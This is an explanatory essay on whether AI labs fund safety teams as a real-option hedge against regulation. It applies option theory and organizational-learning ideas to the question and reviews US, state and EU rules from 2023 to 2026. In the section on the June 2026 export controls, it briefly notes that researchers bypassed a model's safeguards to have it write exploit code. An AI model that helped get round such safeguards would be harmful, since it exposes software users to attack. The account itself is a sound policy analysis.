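# Do AI labs invest in safety as a hedge against future regulation?

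## Real options, organizational ambidexterity and the safety work of AI labs

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also pay people to study how the models could cause harm, test them for dangerous abilities and write public rules for the company's own conduct, often without being legally required to. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such rules in 2025. It finds that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

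A company might pay for safety work that no law demands because it expects binding rules or large lawsuits. If they come, a lab that already has the staff, tests and procedures can comply quickly, while a lab without them may have to hold back products. Safety spending would then be a modest expense now that pays off if regulation arrives. It is an open question whether it works this way, and whether such spending can survive once competition makes engineers and computing time more valuable elsewhere in the firm.

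Labs connect safety with regulation in their own documents. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic therefore treats regulation as a possible result of doing too little on safety. This is weak evidence about motive, because a company selling shares has to list whatever might hurt its investors, and such risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In a letter in the same filing, Anthropic's founders said instead that the company exists to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

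### What safety work consists of

"Safety" covers several activities that differ in cost, in the skills they need and in how much of them an outsider can see.

| Kind of work | What it involves | What outsiders can count | What they mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, and working out what happens inside them | Papers, blog posts, names of teams | Staff, computing power, unpublished results |
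| Dangerous-capability tests | Checking whether a model could, for example, carry out cyberattacks or copy itself without permission | Published test reports, names of outside testers | How hard the testers pushed the model |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring that block misuse or catch a misbehaving model | Benchmark scores, rewards for reported flaws | Running costs, sales lost to refusals |
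| Security | Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft | Very little | Budgets and most defenses |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them | Texts, versions, dates | How closely staff follow them |
| Governance staff | People who run the framework, review releases and deal with regulators and internal complaints | Named officers and committees | Numbers, and releases they delayed |

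Labs divide safety work among teams differently, which makes comparison harder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed nine companies for its graded review, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), and asked each to name its technical safety teams and give their approximate size. OpenAI named two team leaders and eight subteams and projects, from interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) to dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a "frontier red team" that probes models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for security. None of the three gave a headcount. The Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into forbidden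 answers.

Outside estimates of safety staffing are rough. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, compared the number of safety staff with the total workforce. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The percentage depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who maintains a misuse filter might be counted as safety staff in one tally and as product staff in another, and a security engineer who guards the model weights might appear in neither.

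Job advertisements give another partial view. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but the study gives no separate figure for safety research. They warn that a posting describes a job a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, now archives both companies' postings daily in *Leading AI companies*, along with data on labs' staff, funding and computing power. Outsiders can therefore track a lab's size fairly well but cannot tell how much of it works on safety.

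Money and computing power are even harder to track. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting model weights, and its reviewers look instead at how labs assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about the computing power it uses for training, so the share that goes to safety experiments is also unknown. Outside testing is better documented. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments lists the British and American government institutes and the nonprofit METR among the bodies that have evaluated its models. Because no series of safety budgets exists to compare with the history of regulation, any test of the hedge idea has to rely on published policies, teams that appear or disappear, and releases that a lab delays.

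### What a real option is

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step later, gained by spending something now. For example, an oil firm might pay $2 million for a five-year lease on land where it may drill, plus $100,000 a year in rent. A well would cost $20 million, but the oil would sell for only $18 million at today's price, so the firm waits. If the oil's value rises to $30 million, the firm drills and makes $10 million on the well, against at most $2.5 million spent on the lease and rent. If the price stays low, the firm lets the lease expire and loses the $2.5 million, but it avoids spending $20 million on an unprofitable well.

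The $2 million is the initial outlay, and the annual rent is the carrying cost of keeping the option open. The firm exercises the option by drilling, and the option expires at the end of the fifth year. The firm abandons the option if it gives up the lease in the third year because it no longer expects the price to recover.

The term "real option" comes from the finance economist Stewart Myers, who used it in *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977) for growth opportunities whose value depends on what a firm later chooses to invest. Myers (1976) set out the reasoning in an earlier working paper of the same title. Part of a firm's market value comes from assets it already has, and part from the chance to make good investments in the future. The firm will take such a chance only if the asset it would gain turns out to be worth more than it costs to acquire. That makes the opportunity resemble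 a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Myers also points out in the working paper that almost every asset is partly an option, since its payoff depends on later optional spending, including spending on maintenance and advertising. Calling a safety team an option is therefore not very informative. The hedge hypothesis has to make the stronger claim that labs keep such teams largely because of what they would be worth under regulation, and that spending moves with that value.

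Myers was trying to explain why companies borrow less than the tax advantages of debt would suggest. Suppose the oil firm has no other assets and owes its lenders $12 million, due after it decides whether to drill. If the oil is worth $30 million, the well is still a good investment. But the shareholders would put in $20 million and keep only $18 million after repaying the lenders, so they would let the lease lapse. A valuable option can go unused when someone else collects too much of the payoff. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI accident likewise goes to people outside the lab, so a safety capability may be worth much less to the lab than to society.

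For a lab, the initial outlay is the cost of hiring specialists and building tests. The carrying cost is the yearly expense of maintaining them, including salaries, computing power and the revenue lost when a safety check delays a release. The lab exercises the option by scaling up the capability when a rule or a lawsuit makes it valuable. Unlike a lease, the option has no contractual expiry date, but a testing team gradually loses value when experienced people leave or when new models outgrow the old tests. The lab also lacks the oil firm's exclusive right, since a rival can hire similar people. If trained evaluators were easy to find at short notice, there would be little reason to employ them early. Unlike an idle lease, safety work is useful before any rule arrives, for instance because it catches faults that would annoy customers. Only the part of its value that depends on future regulation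 or liability belongs to the option. Valuing that part requires estimating the odds of a rule and the cost of waiting.

### How an option differs from insurance and from a hedge

Insurance is a contract under which someone else pays when a specified loss occurs, though people often use "insurance" and "hedge" loosely for any precautionary spending. A lab with a safety team receives no such payment when a statute passes. It still has to do the work of complying, but the team gives it a head start.

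A hedge is an outlay that pays off when the rest of the business loses, so an option may or may not be a hedge. A drilling lease, for example, is an option that gains value when oil prices rise. It would be a hedge for an airline, which suffers when fuel prices rise, but for an oil company it adds to a bet the company has already made. Safety capability is a hedge for a lab only if the rules that make it valuable would otherwise hurt the lab, by delaying its models or raising its costs. If a lab were so well prepared that it expected strict rules to drive out its competitors, it would stand to gain from regulation overall, and its safety spending would still be an option, but as a bet on regulation rather than a hedge against it.

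Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies the idea of a real option to lawmakers, who can regulate AI now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Economists use the term "option to wait" for the value of delaying a hard-to-reverse step until uncertainty clears. Rinehart uses it to argue against passing AI bills early and does not discuss labs' safety budgets, but the essay does observe that companies experience the lawmakers' flexibility as regulatory uncertainty. If the hedge hypothesis is right, a legislature that waits gives labs a reason to prepare, as long as they believe it may eventually act.

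### Exploitation, exploration and ambidexterity

An option can be worth its carrying cost and still be hard for an organization to keep. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) is the classic account of this difficulty. It distinguishes exploitation, the refinement and efficient use of what a firm already knows how to do, from exploration, the search for new possibilities through experiment, risk-taking and play. A firm that only explores pays for many experiments but gains little from them, because it never becomes good at anything in particular. Exploitation alone may leave a firm very good at something that is no longer the best thing to do.

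Exploration and exploitation compete for the same money and people, and exploitation has the advantage. March observes that the returns from exploration are less certain, come later and often turn up in a different part of the organization from the one that did the work. Exploitation brings quick and clear feedback. A sales team learns within months whether a new approach works. If it does, the team repeats it, gets better at it and earns more, which strengthens the case for giving the team more resources and makes exploration look worse by comparison. This can happen even under sensible, far-sighted managers, because they learn from experience and the results of exploitation arrive sooner. Over time the process can leave a firm unable to adapt.

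The article also contains a simulation that shows why dissent has value. An organization of 50 people tries to learn 30 facts that no one can observe directly. Individuals gradually adopt the organization's official beliefs, and those beliefs shift toward the majority view among the people who are more accurate than the organization. When individuals conformed quickly, everyone agreed sooner but the organization ended up knowing less. It learned most when it picked up ideas quickly from people who were slow to conform, because it could learn only from those who differed from it. The simulation illustrates a mechanism but does not measure actual firms. If the mechanism holds in an AI lab, safety researchers who quickly adopt the outlook of the product teams would be less useful as a source of unwelcome news.

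Only some safety work is exploration in March's sense. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving out dangerous instructions has users and visible failures, and its makers quickly learn whether it works. Research on how to control models far more capable than today's has no users, visible failures or quick feedback. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute similarly distinguishes immediate product safety from forward-looking research. March's argument implies that the forward-looking work is more vulnerable to cuts when money or computing power runs short, even in a lab whose total safety staff is growing.

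The labs' hiring is consistent with strong exploitation. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's over the year to March 2026. This does not show that sales work displaced safety research. Companies with fast-growing revenue would hire salespeople in any case, and the number of researchers can grow even as their share of the total falls.

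Organizational ambidexterity is a firm's ability to exploit its current business while exploring uncertain future ones. A firm can attempt this through structural separation, placing the two kinds of work in different units that share only senior management. A separate unit can keep its own goals and pace, but the main business may ignore it. AI labs have tried both separate safety teams and safety staff inside product groups.

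### Why the hypothesis needs both ideas

Option theory helps assess whether a safety capability is worth holding, but in its simple form it assumes that a firm will maintain a valuable option. March's work explains why a firm might fail to do so, but offers no way to tell whether the neglected activity was worth its cost. Together they suggest the hypothesis that safety work at AI labs is partly an option on future regulation and liability, and that it lasts only where the organization can protect it from being displaced by activities with quicker returns.

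Neither Myers nor March was writing about AI labs, and no study appears to have valued labs' safety spending as an option on regulation. The hypothesis combines two older ideas and is not an established finding about how labs behave. It is also hard to test. A lab that closes a safety team may be right to stop paying for an option that has lost its value, or it may be giving up a valuable option to free computing power for this quarter's product. Outsiders can hardly distinguish the two without independent evidence of how likely regulation was at the time.

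## How uncertain regulation can make safety work worth paying for

Whether a lab gains by preparing for a rule that does not yet exist depends on how likely the rule is, how much being ready would save, and how much staying ready costs in the meantime. A short formula, derived from standard option reasoning, connects these quantities. The examples use invented figures.

### The value of staying ready

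Suppose a lab has a team that can test its models as a future law might require. The law has a chance L of arriving each year. If it does, the lab saves an amount S compared with a lab that starts preparing that day, for instance because it doesn't have to delay a product while it hires testers. Keeping the team costs c a year. The discount rate r is how much less a dollar is worth next year than now. At r = 5%, the lab values $105 next year the same as $100 today.

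Let V be the value today of having the team and keeping it until the law arrives. At the end of the first year the lab pays c. With probability L the law has arrived, and the lab collects S. With probability 1 − L nothing has happened, and the lab is back where it started, with a team worth V. Discounting these amounts by one year gives:

V = [L × S − c + (1 − L) × V] / (1 + r)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + r and moving every term with V to the left gives V × (r + L) = L × S − c, and therefore:

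V = (L × S − c) / (r + L)

The denominator is always positive, so the team is worth keeping as long as L × S is greater than c, meaning that the saving the lab can expect from one more year of readiness exceeds the cost of that year. The discount rate affects how much the team is worth, but not whether it is worth keeping.

Suppose the saving S is $2 billion and the yearly cost c is $200 million. If L is 20%, the expected saving is $400 million a year, so the lab gains $200 million a year by holding the capability. With r at 5%, the team is worth $800 million. If L is only 5%, the expected saving is $100 million a year, and the lab loses $100 million a year. The lab breaks even at a yearly chance of 10%. The results differ because at 20% the lab waits an average of five years and spends an average of $1 billion to save $2 billion, while at 5% it waits an average of 20 years and spends an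 average of $4 billion to save the same amount.

S is only the part of a regulation's cost that early preparation would save the lab. A ban on training larger models could cost a lab many billions, but a testing team would barely reduce that loss, so S would be close to zero. S is also small if the law gives long notice. If a law takes effect two years after it passes and a lab can build a team in one year, an unprepared lab has time to catch up. Early preparation saves the most when rules take effect quickly and require skills that take a long time to acquire.

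The carrying cost c should be net of whatever the team would earn the lab without regulation. If the testers catch faults that would otherwise lose the lab $80 million a year in sales, the net cost is $120 million and the break-even chance falls from 10% to 6%. Close competition raises both S and c, because a delay then loses more customers and the testers' time is worth more elsewhere in the firm.

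The regulatory threat to a lab depends on how likely the lab thinks binding rules are over a given period and how costly they would be. The expected saving from being ready for a rule is the chance of the rule multiplied by what readiness would save. A 2% yearly chance of a rule therefore justifies as much spending as a 20% chance if readiness would save $20 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Outsiders who see that a bill has become less likely to pass cannot conclude that the hedge has lost its value unless they also know what the lab thinks the remaining possibilities would cost.

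### Keeping a team through a lull

The formula treats L as constant, but an election or a failed bill can change it within weeks. If a lab could dismiss its testers and later hire equally good ones without expense or delay, it would close the team whenever L fell below 10% and reopen it whenever L rose above 10%. In practice, it would have to recruit again and wait for the new people to learn its systems.

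Suppose rebuilding the team costs $300 million. If L drops to 5%, keeping the team loses the lab $100 million a year, so the lab should keep it through a lull of up to about three years, ignoring discounting. If L drops to zero, the lab loses the team's full cost of $200 million a year, and the limit falls to 18 months. The limit is also 18 months if L is 5% but the lab thinks the threat has only an even chance of ever returning, because keeping the team then saves an expected $150 million in rebuilding costs.

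If building a new team costs the same $300 million, V has to exceed that before a lab should build one, which requires a yearly chance of almost 13% when r is 5%. At 11%, a lab should keep a team it already has but should not build a new one, so two labs with identical beliefs about regulation can behave differently because of their past decisions.

Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms commonly wait to invest until a product's price is well above its long-run average cost. Once in business, they may absorb operating losses for a long time before they leave. Economists call this kind of inertia "hysteresis."

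Firms can do the opposite with research projects. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) modeled a firm whose research has unpredictable results and found that the firm tends to abandon the research quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it could still expect a profit. A testing team mostly knows how to do its job, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone will require testing. Research on controlling much more capable models, however, may fail. Dixit's inertia is therefore probably a better guide to how long labs will keep testing teams than to how long they will keep funding that research.

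### When uncertainty adds value

A lab may be unsure both whether a rule will come and how much its capability will be worth if it does. The second uncertainty can make the capability more valuable. Suppose scaling it up costs 1. If the benefit is certain to be 1, the option to scale up is worth nothing. If the benefit is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average is still 1, but the lab can scale up only when the benefit turns out to be 2. It then has an even chance of gaining 1, so the option is worth 0.5. With a narrower range, such as an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5, the option is worth only 0.25.

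The lab gets this extra value only if it learns how large the benefit is before it has to pay to scale up, and is free to decline. A lab that had to scale up in every case would gain nothing on average. If a law required every developer to carry out the full set of tests, a lab could decline only by withdrawing its product from the market.

The $2 billion saving in the earlier example could be an average of this kind. Suppose that scaling up costs $1 billion, and that readiness brings $5 billion under a strict rule and nothing under a mild one, with the two equally likely. A lab that can choose will scale up only under the strict rule and average $2 billion. A lab that has to scale up either way averages $1.5 billion, so its team needs a yearly chance of about 13%, rather than 10%, to break even.

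A flexible safety team can therefore become more valuable when regulation becomes less predictable, even if regulation becomes no more likely. A firm promise of mild rules would make the team less valuable.

### Waiting, building and keeping a foothold

Uncertainty can also be a reason to delay spending. The standard account is Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). As Tan (2026) summarizes it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake, so a rational firm will often postpone an expensive investment it cannot undo, although waiting is less attractive in a race whose winner gains a large advantage. The option to wait implies that a lab facing an unsettled bill should spend less on preparing for the rules when they are less certain, which is the opposite of what the hedge hypothesis predicts.

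Which effect is stronger depends on how much the lab spends and whether it can recover the money. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing next year. If it passes, compliance is worth $1 billion to the lab because it keeps a product on the market. A full compliance system costs $400 million and has no other use. A lab that starts from nothing after the vote loses $500 million in sales while it catches up. A small team costing $50 million for the year would let the lab build the system after the vote without that delay.

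| What the lab does now | If the bill passes | If the bill fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the full system | gains $600 million | loses $400 million | gains $100 million |
| Does nothing | gains $100 million | no gain or loss | gains $50 million |
| Keeps a small team | gains $550 million | loses $50 million | gains $250 million |

Building the full system would be profitable on average, so it would pass a conventional investment appraisal. The small team is better because it avoids wasting $400 million if the bill fails. It is also better than doing nothing, since an even chance of avoiding a $500 million delay is worth $250 million and the team costs only $50 million. This is the earlier condition, L × S greater than c, applied to a single year. If starting late cost only $80 million, doing nothing would be the best choice, with an average gain of $260 million.

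Management scholars call such a small early investment a foothold, an idea Bowman and Hurry developed in 1993. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) draw on that work for two tests in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. A resource has no option value if it generates no future choices and gives no preferential access to later opportunities. A testing team clearly creates choices for a lab. Rivals can hire similar people, so any preferential access probably comes from knowledge of the lab's own models, which a new tester would need time to acquire.

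A firm may also be able to make its foothold more valuable. McGrath (1997) argues in *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* that firms can increase an option's value by investing to change the conditions that limit it, ideally in ways that suit them in particular. A lab might do this by persuading lawmakers to adopt testing procedures it already uses, which would raise S for that lab. Companies also lobby simply to reduce uncertainty. Rinehart suggests this is the more likely reason Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps, since one federal law is easier to comply with than a collection of state bills. A lab that gets a clear rule this way has less need to keep a flexible team.

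### How companies have behaved under uncertain rules

Climate policy offers a test of whether companies wait to invest, because European power companies had to make long-lived investments while the rules on carbon emissions were still changing. Gronwald and Ketterer (2009) found that the price of European emission allowances, the permits companies need to emit carbon dioxide, was prone to unexpected jumps. Using option theory, they inferred from these jumps that companies were likely to postpone investment in cleaner technology, but they did not observe what companies did.

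In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, a case study covering 80% of German power generation, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that uncertainty did not necessarily make companies postpone investments. Some companies invested to secure resources that would help them compete, or to use resources they already had. Others were responding to what society expected of them. According to *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the study's publisher, companies were often quicker to invest if they expected to benefit from moving before competitors or saw synergies with their other investments.

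The first two motives fit the formula, because an advantage over slower competitors raises S and synergies lower the net carrying cost. Social expectations do not fit it, because a company might invest to satisfy them even if it saw no chance of a new rule. The study therefore shows that companies can prepare despite uncertainty, but it does not show that they were buying an option. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a power company has to build plants under any carbon policy, while a lab can sell a chatbot without employing anyone to test it for dangerous abilities.

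*Risk Management, Real Options, Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005) also applies option theory to corporate social responsibility, which is spending on social or environmental goals beyond what the law requires. Husted argued that such spending gives a company the option to call on the support of customers, employees and other stakeholders later, so companies that do more of it should face less downside business risk. This is close to the hedge hypothesis, except that the company gains stakeholder support instead of regulatory readiness.

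Husted's model assumes that a company loses nothing by waiting, in which case it would always put off the spending until the last moment. Cassimon, Engelen and Van Liedekerke (2014) point out this gap in *When do firms invest in corporate social responsibility* and add a penalty for delay, such as the gradual loss of stakeholders' support. In their model, a company invests once the net gain from acting now exceeds the value of waiting. They treat responsible spending as exercising an option, while Husted also describes it as buying one. Uncertainty encourages a company to buy a cheap option but discourages it from exercising an expensive one, so the same unsettled bill can lead a lab to fund a testing team but put off a full compliance system.

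Cassimon and colleagues illustrate their model with IHC Caland, a Dutch offshore and shipbuilding company that worked in Burma under its military regime. In 1998 it won a contract there worth several hundred million euros, and human rights groups demanded that it withdraw. Withdrawal would have been very expensive, no important client or lender had objected, and the chief executive pointed out that the Dutch government had not forbidden such investments. The company kept the contract. By 2000 a bank and a pension fund had sold their shares, and IHC Caland had presented a code of conduct that still allowed it to do business in Burma. Many people saw the code as just for show. In 2003 five major Dutch banks announced that they would stop financing Burmese projects. The company then stopped accepting new orders from the country and gave up one worth six million euros, but it continued to honor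 its existing contracts.

The published policy came three years before the change in conduct and cost the company little. The law never forced the change, which followed pressure from lenders and investors, so being ready can benefit a company even if a government does not act. The case is a weak test of option theory because Cassimon and colleagues judged the costs, benefits and uncertainty at each stage from the same events they wanted to explain, rather than measuring them independently. An option model can describe the company's timing, but the case does not show that the company's managers reasoned this way.

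Spending on social responsibility can also lead a firm to make a commercial investment sooner. *Time to invest in corporate social responsibility* presents a model prompted by the restructuring of the German utilities RWE and E.ON. In that model, a firm always postpones a polluting project that has no responsibility component, but adding one can lead it to invest immediately. Similarly, if a safeguard let a lab release an AI model sooner, the lab would have a reason to pay for it even if it expected no regulation.

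### Whether a lab can manage safety work as an option

All these models assume that a firm stops spending when stopping is best. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, question that assumption. An option limits its holder's losses only because the holder can walk away. A company that keeps making small payments without clear criteria for ending them is not managing the project as an option, even if the payments look cautious.

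A financial option has an expiry date and a visible market price, and its holder cannot change the value of the underlying asset. Corporate research projects often have none of these features. When a project misses a target, its managers can argue that more money, a different technique or another market would make it succeed, and nobody can prove them wrong. Closing a project can also damage the career of the manager who runs it, though it may matter little to an executive who oversees many. Adner and Levinthal heard about a "death row" at one technology company, a set of projects that kept surviving after the company had formally marked them for closure.

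Their solution is to fix a project's goals, milestones and deadlines before it starts. But a team that must keep to its original plan may have to drop a promising, unexpected discovery. They therefore think option reasoning is better suited to well-specified investments, such as a factory abroad, than to open-ended technology development.

McGrath and colleagues replied that this definition is too narrow, because a firm can also expand, shrink, delay or redirect a project instead of abandoning it. They also argued that a firm's criteria should change as it learns. In their example, a company sends an expedition up an uncharted river in search of gold. It cannot set a sensible stopping point in advance, because it does not know how the river bends or where the gold lies. When the expedition finds the gold closer to the coast than expected, the company gives up its plan to use boats and builds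 a railroad.

McGrath and colleagues blame management, not option theory, when companies fail to stop bad projects. Their remedies include publicly stated spending limits and having different people start and evaluate a project. They also describe a company team that had planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth wireless services but replaced it with a series of small launches after McGrath's advice. The company later ended the stand-alone venture and added the work to an existing business, which was easier because it had committed less money.

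In reply to critics, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that they were treating a strategic tradeoff as a simple problem of implementation. A company that is good at stopping projects will also miss some of the discoveries that a more patient company would have made. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) highlights cases in which sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered, make it rational to keep investing. A project that was not worth starting may be worth finishing, since only the remaining cost counts.

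The evidence on whether companies follow option reasoning is mixed. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, analyzed a large sample of pharmaceutical patents and found that the companies' research investments were consistent with it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge a less favorable result from Reuer and Leiblein, who found that operating internationally did not limit firms' losses, as option theory might suggest it would. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, separates three behaviors: investing in sequence, committing little at first, and moving resources between projects. Companies that invested in sequence had higher sales of new products, but neither of the other two behaviors had a direct effect. A small initial outlay is therefore not enough to show that a company is using an option well. Chintakananda,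 McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still found challenges with the strategic value and appropriate use of real options.

A safety capability kept for regulatory reasons meets some of Adner and Levinthal's conditions better than most corporate research does. The passage of a law is public, and labs can lobby but can't decide the outcome alone. A lab could decide in advance to close a compliance team if no major market had adopted a testing requirement by a certain year. Such a criterion would be much harder to write for research on controlling future models, because a lack of results never proves that the next attempt will fail.

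McGrath and colleagues' definition of real options is too broad to help test the hedge hypothesis. Adner and Levinthal's is more useful because it implies behavior that outsiders might observe. They expect companies that manage real options to abandon projects earlier and more often than other companies do, and to use formal milestones when deciding whether to continue.

A lab can ignore money it has already spent and still have good reason to keep its safety team through a lull. If it has spent $1 billion on the team, it should ignore that sum when deciding whether to keep the team, but it should count the $300 million it would have to spend on rebuilding. From outside, a team kept for this reason looks the same as one kept because nobody wants to close it. The difference is easiest to see if the lab decided beforehand how long a lull it would accept.

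### What the option account predicts

If labs keep safety capabilities as an option on regulation, four predictions follow from these arguments.

1. The outlay should be small compared with the cost of full compliance. It should grow when a rule becomes more likely or when readiness would save more, and shrink when either falls. Safety work that customers would pay for anyway should change much less. If spending stayed flat through large swings in the regulatory threat, the hedge would be a poor explanation for it.

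2. While the content of a rule is unsettled, labs should prefer staff and tests that would be useful under many possible rules, and put off expensive systems that fit only one. They should build those systems once the text is final and the deadline is close. A lab that makes large, irreversible investments well before that point probably has another motive, unless starting late would be very costly.

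3. After a lasting fall in the regulatory threat, labs should close the work that has the least value apart from compliance, preferably under criteria they set beforehand. They should keep it through a short fall. If a lab closes such a team while the threat is growing, either the cost of keeping the team has risen even faster or the lab was not managing it as an option.

4. Capabilities that are expensive to rebuild should survive a lull longer than those a lab can easily replace. A lab that has closed a team should rebuild it if the threat returns, but only once the threat is well above the level that would have justified keeping the old team.

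## Which rules have arrived and which safety work they reward

Part of the regulatory threat to AI labs became law between 2023 and 2026. California has a safety statute in force, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union can now fine developers of general-purpose models. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models with about 90 minutes' notice. How much a lab gains by preparing depends on which activities these rules call for and what an unprepared lab could lose.

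### How the rules arrived

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration then spent much of 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government out of the AI industry and trying to prevent states from regulating it, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

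California's first attempt at a safety law, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then convened a working group to design a policy for such models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill that followed, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

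New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act closely follows SB 53 but differs on incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a lab's duties there could grow without another vote. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

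The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to list the state laws it considered "onerous," and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* expected California's to be among the targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

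Congress could override SB 53, but the main drafts would replace it with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026 that would suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, while requiring large developers to publish safety information and submit to independent verification. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026. A lab that dismissed its testers because it expected an override might need them again under the federal law that replaced SB 53.

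The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers.

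### The June 2026 order and the export controls

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute.

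Ten days later the Commerce Department found such authority in export control law. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), it told Anthropic to obtain a license before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

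Anthropic had prepared for this kind of problem, but its precautions did not prevent the shutdown. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. It had also started keeping customer data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it said had real costs with customers.

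The government lifted the controls after almost three weeks. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and a federal testing center had checked it. Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to future models before release, quickly share information on jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

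Other labs faced similar pressure. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch nearly two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the voluntary system had become a licensing regime in practice, since every lab could see what had happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A lab can therefore expect federal scrutiny without knowing what it has to demonstrate.

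### Which safety work meets the rules

The three sets of written rules overlap heavily, and most of what they require resembles work the larger labs were already doing. In the table, a "system card" is a report that a lab publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks.

| Duty | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU code of practice | Lab work that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
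| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it, review it yearly, and justify any material change within 30 days | Broadly as in SB 53 | Write one, follow it and share it with the Commission | Existing safety frameworks and the staff who run them |
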